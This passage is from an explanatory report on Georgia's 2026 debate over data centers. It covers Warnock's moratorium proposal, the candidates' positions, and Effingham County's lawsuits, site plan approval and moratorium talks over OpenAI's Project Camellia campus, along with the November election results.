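Eric Johnson, a member of the authority's board, had reportedly said, "You can't have a public negotiation," a remark The Current GA printed alongside Warnock's criticism. Negotiating in private is reasonable for prices and tax terms. But Johnson added that the public would have answered "No data center" because of misinformation, social media and "what Virginia looks like".

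That is a different and much weaker argument. Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, so its appearance is relevant evidence, even if a single campus in Effingham would look different. Officials could also have corrected false claims in public, as they tried to do after the announcement. Johnson's remark is also awkward for Kemp, who said nobody was trying to force data centers on people who did not want them. Johnson expected residents to say no and gave that as a reason not to ask.

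Residents who met Warnock welcomed his visit to their often Republican county. Isaiah Scott told Jones he was proud to see people voicing their opinions. In the remarks Jones reported, Scott and John Smith talked about being heard and about their own county, and neither endorsed a statewide halt.

### Where the candidates stood

Bottoms was the only major candidate for governor who wanted a moratorium, which she described as a temporary pause on building new data centers while officials studied their effects. She acknowledged that some rural leaders see the projects as a lifeline. In September she told the Journal-Constitution's podcast that there were "too many unknowns" and that, as far as she knew, the state had "not been forthright" about the likely impact. She had been more favorable to data centers as mayor of Atlanta, when her administration helped advance one. Her campaign told Bunch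 that this project was much smaller than the campuses companies now propose.

Rick Jackson, her Republican opponent, opposed a moratorium, according to FOX 5 Atlanta. Shortly before Warnock's visit, he had set out his own policy in a newspaper column that did not mention a moratorium. Jackson (2026) wrote that decisions about data centers should never be made "behind closed doors" and listed five conditions that overlap heavily with Warnock's.

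| Subject | Warnock | Jackson |
|---|---|---|
| Local consent | Not among his conditions | Local government and the community must both support the project |
| Utility bills | No increase because of the data center | Data centers pay all the costs they create or supply their own power and water |
| Taxes | No "sweetheart" giveaways | Incentives allowed, with a written local benefit beyond jobs |
| Secrecy | No NDAs | The public can review every agreement |
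| Air and water | No pollution | Strict standards, set partly by executive order |
| Noise and light | No ambiguity | Not mentioned |

Jackson demanded that local communities have a say, which Warnock's list leaves out. He did not explain how to measure a community's support, which is difficult in a case like Effingham's, where officials backed the project but thousands of people signed a petition against it. His transparency condition is also weaker in one respect, because officials could negotiate an agreement in secret and publish it only after signing.

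If the state strictly enforced Jackson's conditions, the result would be close to Warnock's moratorium with its exemptions. Until then, Jackson would let companies keep building under the current rules.

The Current GA contacted both senators' offices on the day Warnock spoke but reported no view from Ossoff on the moratorium. In January, Axios had noted that Ossoff, who faced a competitive race that year, had not yet taken up the issue.

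In April, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the head of FERC, the federal energy regulator that Warnock had written to in 2025. Ossoff said his office was investigating whether data centers were raising power bills, and he asked the agency to judge whether technology companies' promises to "pay their own way" were credible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ossoff Probes Energy Impact of AI Data Centers in Georgia*. In *Letter to FERC* (2026), he also asked how the agency would respond if demand grew faster than forecast. Two Republican members of Georgia's Public Service Commission, Jason Shaw and Tricia Pridemore, also wrote to FERC to list the protections they had already adopted, Metro Atlanta CEO's *Chairman Shaw, Commissioner Pridemore Address Data Center Issues in Letter to FERC* (2026) reported.

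Ossoff was asking about the same costs as Warnock, but through an agency that does not decide whether anyone may build a data center. The subject came up again on October 8 in his first debate with Collins, according to News From The States' *Collins, Ossoff trade personal insults during Georgia's first US Senate debate* (2026). Collins's position was close to Kemp's.

### Divisions within the parties

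Kemp disagreed with many Republican voters about data centers. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll in April found that nearly 53 percent of likely Republican primary voters disapproved of a data center in their community, compared with more than 75 percent of likely Democratic primary voters. Amy Sharma, who runs the nonprofit Science for Georgia, told the newspaper that she had expected Kemp to notice "the writing on the wall". But voters who disapprove of a nearby data center may not want a statewide halt, and Kemp's defense of local choice may appeal to some of them.

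In July, Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator from Rome, in northwest Georgia, spoke of "a lot of hidden costs" that fall on consumers (quoted in Buis, 2026, *The Data Center Question*). He told the Journal-Constitution that he would welcome developers who paid their share of taxes and utility costs and used water efficiently. His conditions on taxes and utility costs are roughly Warnock's, without the moratorium.

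Some Republicans also had personal ties to the industry. Jackson had invested in a Texas data center, which he said helped him understand the debate. The father of Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost the nomination to Jackson, owned the land for one of Georgia's largest planned data centers, Axios reported. *Growth of data centers becomes a defining issue of the midterms* (Rocha, 2026) reports that candidates from both parties were facing questions about their data center interests by mid-October.

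Democrats agreed more about the problem than about the remedy. Ruwa Romman, the state representative who wrote the first moratorium bill, told Axios that opposition in Georgia had begun in rural areas rather than on the left, with people who did not want to "lose that river". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that some trade unions nationally supported data centers because building them creates jobs, and that the industry had spent millions attacking its political opponents. Democrats who backed a moratorium therefore risked angering both the industry and some of the unions that had traditionally been their allies.

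## What happened from September to December 2026

On August 29, the morning after Warnock's press conference, Effingham County commissioners held a work session on Project Camellia, where residents demanded a local moratorium. By the end of November, the commissioners had approved OpenAI's preliminary site plan but had not adopted a moratorium.

### The county workshop

About 75 people filled the commission chambers in Springfield and another 25 listened from a room across the hall, according to the Effingham Herald. This was the commissioners' first session devoted to hearing from residents about the project. The Current (2026) reported that OpenAI sent nobody and that the commission's chairman, Damon Rahn, was absent.

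County manager Tim Callanan spoke first, for almost an hour and a half of the scheduled three hours. He stressed that the IDA, which negotiated the deal, is independent of the elected commissioners. Al Levey, a resident, interrupted and accused him of talking in order to limit people's questions, and the crowd applauded. The commissioners then let speakers run past their three-minute limit and stayed about 90 minutes beyond the scheduled end.

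The Effingham Herald paraphrased Commissioner Beth Helmly as suggesting that development authorities should become independent of elected boards, but her own words suggest the opposite. She said the authorities "truly are" independent, that only the state legislature could change this, and that the county might need to pursue that change. A law giving elected officials more control over development authorities would have addressed the secrecy in Effingham more directly than Warnock's ban on NDAs, which does not affect who makes the decision.

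Residents also raised concerns that were not on Warnock's list, including hurricanes and fires in the large batteries that would supply backup power. Carrie Weber, who had met Warnock the day before, said rural parts of the county already lose electricity for eight to 14 days after a storm. She feared the utility would restore power to the data center first. Callanan replied that OpenAI had discussed paying for equipment and training for local emergency crews. Another resident asked whether the campus would push up the price of natural gas, and Commissioner Roger Burdette admitted he was "a little concerned about that as well".

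John Smith, who leads the Protect Effingham Alliance, repeated Warnock's line that this was not OpenAI County. He said the county had needed his proposed 18-month moratorium six months earlier. Helmly and Burdette were open to the idea and also wanted to make data centers a conditional use, which would require a public review before each future project is approved. Helmly said she knew of no deadline that would prevent the county from pushing back and getting "everything in writing".

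### The zoning lawsuit

On September 2, Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr. and Raymond Carver sued Effingham County, where they live, in its Superior Court. Carver lives near the site and had met Warnock. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026) reports that they are challenging Ordinance 2026-352, to which commissioners gave final approval on August 4. According to the complaint, the ordinance allowed data centers on land already zoned for industry. The county's code requires the Planning Board and the commission to each hold a hearing before such a change, and the plaintiffs say neither hearing took place.

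The county says data centers had been a by-right use since a rewrite of the zoning code that began in 2024. If so, OpenAI did not need an ordinance passed two weeks after its announcement.

Both accounts could be true if the 2026 ordinance amended or readopted a table of uses that already listed data centers. The county was still revising its code in October, when commissioners advanced another update, according to Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026). If the table already listed data centers, a judge could strike down the August ordinance and leave the older listing in force, unless the county had skipped the hearings for that listing too. But if the August ordinance was the first valid rule allowing data centers, the IDA approved OpenAI's tax terms two weeks before the zoning permitted the project.

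The county's dates are better supported, because two newspapers separately traced the listing to late 2024 or early 2025, but they don't show whether the county held proper hearings at the time. The commissioners' 2025 retreat in Atlanta was the only known public discussion of data centers, so they probably got little attention at any hearing on the zoning table. The plaintiffs may also have chosen the newer ordinance because people usually have only a short time to challenge a zoning vote in court.

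Maggie Lee, a reporter for The Current GA, wrote that the suit asks the court to declare the unconditional zoning for data centers invalid. The suit does not ask the court to stop construction, but a ruling against the zoning could weaken any claim by OpenAI that it has a vested right to build under it.

The complaint also alleges that Callanan signed an NDA with OpenAI, that commissioners weakened the Planning Board's role without following their own rules, and that officials gave a private corporation information about residents. The plaintiffs have not proved any of these claims in court. If Callanan, the county government's top administrator, did sign an NDA, he was under the same kind of restriction as the IDA's chief executive, and Warnock's condition on NDAs would have applied to both men.

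The county has not publicly answered these accusations. A spokesperson told Lee that the commissioners do not comment on "any pending or ongoing litigation", and the judge was to set the deadline for a formal response. In its first two and a half months, the suit did not delay the project.

### The cases against the IDA and OpenAI

A second lawsuit poses a greater threat to the deal. *Second Lawsuit Targets Effingham IDA Over OpenAI Data Center* (Effingham Herald, 2026) reports that opponents sued the IDA on September 21 under Georgia's open-government laws. The case involves the coastal conservation group One Hundred Miles and the Southern Environmental Law Center. The suit asks a judge to void key parts of the deal, according to *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center* (Lee, 2026).

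By late October the plaintiffs had asked the judge to void the land sale without a trial (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). Courts rule without a trial when both sides agree on the important facts and disagree only about the law. Some of the facts look clear, such as the IDA's short notice for its July vote and the code name on the agenda. But Georgia allows shorter notice for meetings outside the normal schedule, so the IDA has a plausible defense.

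Losing would be expensive for the county as well as for OpenAI, because the IDA planned to pay for local tax cuts with proceeds from the sale. The IDA's board could probably approve the sale again at a meeting with proper notice. Residents could then object before the vote, though the same members could still vote yes.

The same three residents who had challenged the zoning filed the third suit on November 6. The Effingham Herald's *Third Project Camellia Lawsuit Alleges Racketeering* (2026) says they accuse OpenAI and local officials of fraud and civil racketeering. Their attorneys allege a "concerted effort" to keep the project and the land sale secret until officials had committed the land, according to WSB-TV's *OpenAI accused of racketeering, conspiracy over Georgia data center plan* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Georgia county leaders hit with Mafia-style RICO racketeering lawsuit*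 reported that the residents want compensation, partly because they say the project has lowered their property values.

| Filed | Against | Main claim | What the plaintiffs want |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2 | Effingham County | The county skipped required zoning hearings | A ruling that the zoning is invalid |
| September 21 | The IDA | The IDA broke open-meetings and public-records laws | A ruling that voids the land sale and other key parts of the deal |
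| November 6 | OpenAI, the IDA, county officials and others | Fraud, conspiracy and racketeering | Money |

WSB-TV called the November case the second against OpenAI, but Lee reported that the county was the only defendant in the zoning suit.

The racketeering case looks the hardest to win. Legislators wrote racketeering laws mainly to fight organized crime. Private citizens can sue under them, but they have to prove a pattern of crimes. Keeping a negotiation secret is not a crime in itself, and Georgia's development authorities routinely sign NDAs. Even a victory would not stop the campus, because the plaintiffs are asking for damages.

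### The regional review and the wetlands

While opponents prepared their first suit, the project cleared the state-mandated Development of Regional Impact review. The Coastal Regional Commission released its final report on August 26, the same day PSC staff cleared the power contract. The Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward* reported that the commission's report identified concerns about wetlands, floodplains, stormwater, wildlife and water quality.

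Most of these concerns come from the amount of ground OpenAI plans to cover. Buildings, pavement and other hard surfaces would keep rain from soaking into about 65 percent of the site. If that figure applies to all 1,400 acres, hard surfaces would cover about 900 acres, roughly nine times the floor area of the data center buildings. Savannah Riverkeeper, an environmental group, warned that much more stormwater could run off and carry pollutants into nearby waterways. The regional commission advised the county to study the drainage system and the risk of flooding.

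The county did not have to follow this advice. Callanan said the report, which contained many environmental warnings, was the last thing commissioners needed before they could approve a preliminary site plan.

Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) reports that the project also involves a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, which residents questioned before the site plan vote. That is about 5 percent of the site, but wetlands store floodwater, so filling them could add to the runoff that worried Savannah Riverkeeper. Warnock's condition on water pollution would not clearly cover this, since a project can worsen flooding without polluting anything.

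### Two votes on the site plan

A preliminary site plan shows where the buildings will go and whether the layout meets county rules, such as those on buffers and setbacks. Callanan had expected commissioners to review OpenAI's plan on September 14, but they took it up on November 3, Election Day.

Burdette, whose district includes the site, questioned OpenAI's representative, Rich Modliszewski, at length that night. He wanted an assurance that the company would build a 20-foot earth berm to reduce noise, according to Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026). Modliszewski answered that the plan was preliminary and that engineers would deal with many of the details later. Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Tables OpenAI Project Camellia Data Center Plan* (2026) says Burdette needed clearer assurances about noise and safety before he could support the plan. On his motion,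 the commissioners voted unanimously to delay the decision until November 17.

He had good reason to press the point then, because the site plan was one of the commissioners' few chances to negotiate the campus's design. The zoning code allowed data centers by right, so the commissioners had never voted on whether the campus belonged there.

OpenAI returned with a plan for a longer berm and a longer strip of vegetation. The commissioners approved it on November 17, in a unanimous vote according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). Van Brimmer (2026) reported in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast* that officials had challenged the company to go beyond the county's design standards. The plan now has six buildings instead of four, with no increase in total floor area, so the average building shrinks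 from about 1.1 million square feet to just over 700,000. Burdette's delay may well have led to the longer berm, but it did not cause the change to six buildings, because the Effingham Herald had published a six-building layout before the November 3 meeting.

The berm should help the nearest neighbors, but probably less than its height suggests. Banks and walls block high-pitched sound better than low-pitched sound, and residents at the August workshop had complained about low-pitched noise. OpenAI had still not published a noise forecast that would show how much the berm would help those homes.

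Opponents packed the room on November 17 and chanted "shame, shame". Barbara Crowder, 89, told the commissioners that approving the plan was "a big sin". Burdette said the new version left him "much more at ease" and that he often heard from constituents who supported OpenAI and what it was offering the county, such as free school lunches for every student in the district. The Effingham Herald reported that autumn that the company had also given $2 million for a local park.

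These gifts are real benefits, and a free lunch program helps families who would gain nothing from a cut in homeowners' taxes. But the gifts do not address the complaints about noise, water or secrecy.

Kenny Lak, the Rincon attorney who had warned about the aquifer, argued in August that commissioners could refuse the site plan if the project did not suit the land. They may have had less freedom than he thought, because a county that rejects a plan meeting every written standard for a by-right use risks a lawsuit from the developer.

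### Approvals still to come

Van Brimmer described the site plan as the second of three reviews that the campus must pass. Crews were already preparing the land in November, but OpenAI needed more approvals before it could start construction in early 2027:

- The county has to approve a detailed development plan, including its treatment of wetlands and stormwater.
- The company needs land-disturbance permits and building permits.
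- It needs a water and sewer agreement with the county.
- Its diesel backup generators are likely to need a state air permit.

The detailed review gives residents another chance to hold OpenAI to its promises, because engineers will have to provide specifications instead of general assurances. It is less useful to anyone who wants the campus built elsewhere.

Georgia Power must also build substations and transmission lines, and in late August it was waiting for state permits to expand two gas plants, including Plant McIntosh in Effingham County. Problems with any of this would probably delay the campus's opening rather than OpenAI's groundbreaking.

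### Effingham's unfinished moratorium

On November 17, the commissioners also considered a moratorium on future data centers but postponed the decision until January. They said they wanted to hear from the cities in the county and that their attorneys needed to refine the wording. At the same meeting, they introduced the change that would make data centers a conditional use. County rules require a second meeting before a vote on zoning, so the earliest possible vote on the change was December 3.

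Commissioners had good reason to consult the cities, since a county pause would not apply inside them, but they could have adopted a short pause first. Savannah adopted its pause in one afternoon, while Effingham will have taken more than four months to reach a vote.

The Statesboro Herald reported that commissioners said they were unaware of any additional data centers. The delay would do little harm if nobody applied in the meantime, but residents had reason to be wary because county leaders had given a similar assurance in the spring, during the talks with OpenAI.

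The zoning change could matter more than the pause because it would be permanent and would guarantee a public review of each new project, which none of Warnock's five conditions would do. Neither the zoning change nor the pause would apply to Project Camellia.

### The November elections

On November 3, Democrats gained control of several offices that decide statewide data center policy. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned on a moratorium, won the governor's race. Democrats also took the state House and won a majority on the five-member Public Service Commission, while Republicans kept the state Senate.

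One of the new commissioners, Shelia Edwards, said after the election that a moratorium should last longer than a year. The PSC cannot impose one on construction, but its new majority could affect household bills sooner than a moratorium would. In August, Peter Hubbard, a Democratic commissioner, compared Georgia Power's guarantee to "a promissory note" and told the Effingham Herald that it would work only if the commission was willing to enforce it. He said enforcement would take three votes, and Democrats will now have at least that many.

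Hubbard and his colleague Alicia Johnson had already discussed the issue in Effingham in September, when they joined a pediatrician and two local advocates on a panel in Springfield organized by the nonprofit Georgia Conservation Voters. The Effingham Herald's *Georgia Data Center Regulations Sought as OpenAI Project Advances* (2026) reported that regulators and environmentalists called for stronger rules.

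The Democratic victory in Georgia is weak evidence that opposition to data centers decided anyone's vote, although a headline in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution two weeks after the election read "Big Tech had a rough midterm". Democrats also won control of Congress in the same election, which suggests that national politics helped them in Georgia too. Public opposition to data centers had crossed party lines before the election, and Bottoms's opponent, Rick Jackson, had promised strict conditions of his own, so voters who disliked data centers could reasonably have chosen either candidate.

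In a local race, opponents of the OpenAI campus in Effingham ran a write-in candidate, who received almost 1,000 votes, according to Van Brimmer. That is a respectable total for a write-in, but far below the 10,000 signatures on the petition against the project. Signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and some signers may have lived outside the county.

### Warnock's follow-up and the pause in Marietta

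After the Guyton press conference, Warnock promoted the moratorium in an Instagram video, and the following week his office issued a collection of news reports about the visit.

Effingham residents could quote Warnock's call when they confronted their commissioners. However, the commissioners' two proposals are closer to measures that Savannah and its neighbors had already adopted or discussed than to the moratorium with five conditions that Warnock proposed.

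After the legislature convenes in January 2027, a new moratorium bill would have to pass the Republican Senate. The Senate voted in 2026 to end the tax break for data centers but has never voted to stop their construction. Bottoms's election removes the threat of a veto from Kemp.

Cities continued to act on their own. In November the Marietta City Council voted unanimously to extend its moratorium by a year, through December 31, 2027. The vote was a reversal from an earlier proposal to lift the pause and restrict new data centers to heavily industrial areas, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026).

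Residents thanked the council for the extension but criticized how it had handled the subject. One told members they should seek out the public's views instead of waiting for people to ask. A council member agreed that public trust was part of the problem and said people who feel unrepresented get angry whether a decision helps or hurts them.

The extension brings Marietta's pause to more than 17 months, over three times the length of Savannah's initial pause. It gives the city time to write careful rules, but a pause of more than a year carries more legal risk. Other communities in the Atlanta area have lifted their restrictions.

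The pause may have little practical effect in Marietta. Mayor Steve Tumlin has said that the city lacks the electrical capacity for large data centers, including those for AI. The pause therefore mainly affects smaller projects, like the 18 MW storage facility conversion proposed earlier in the year.
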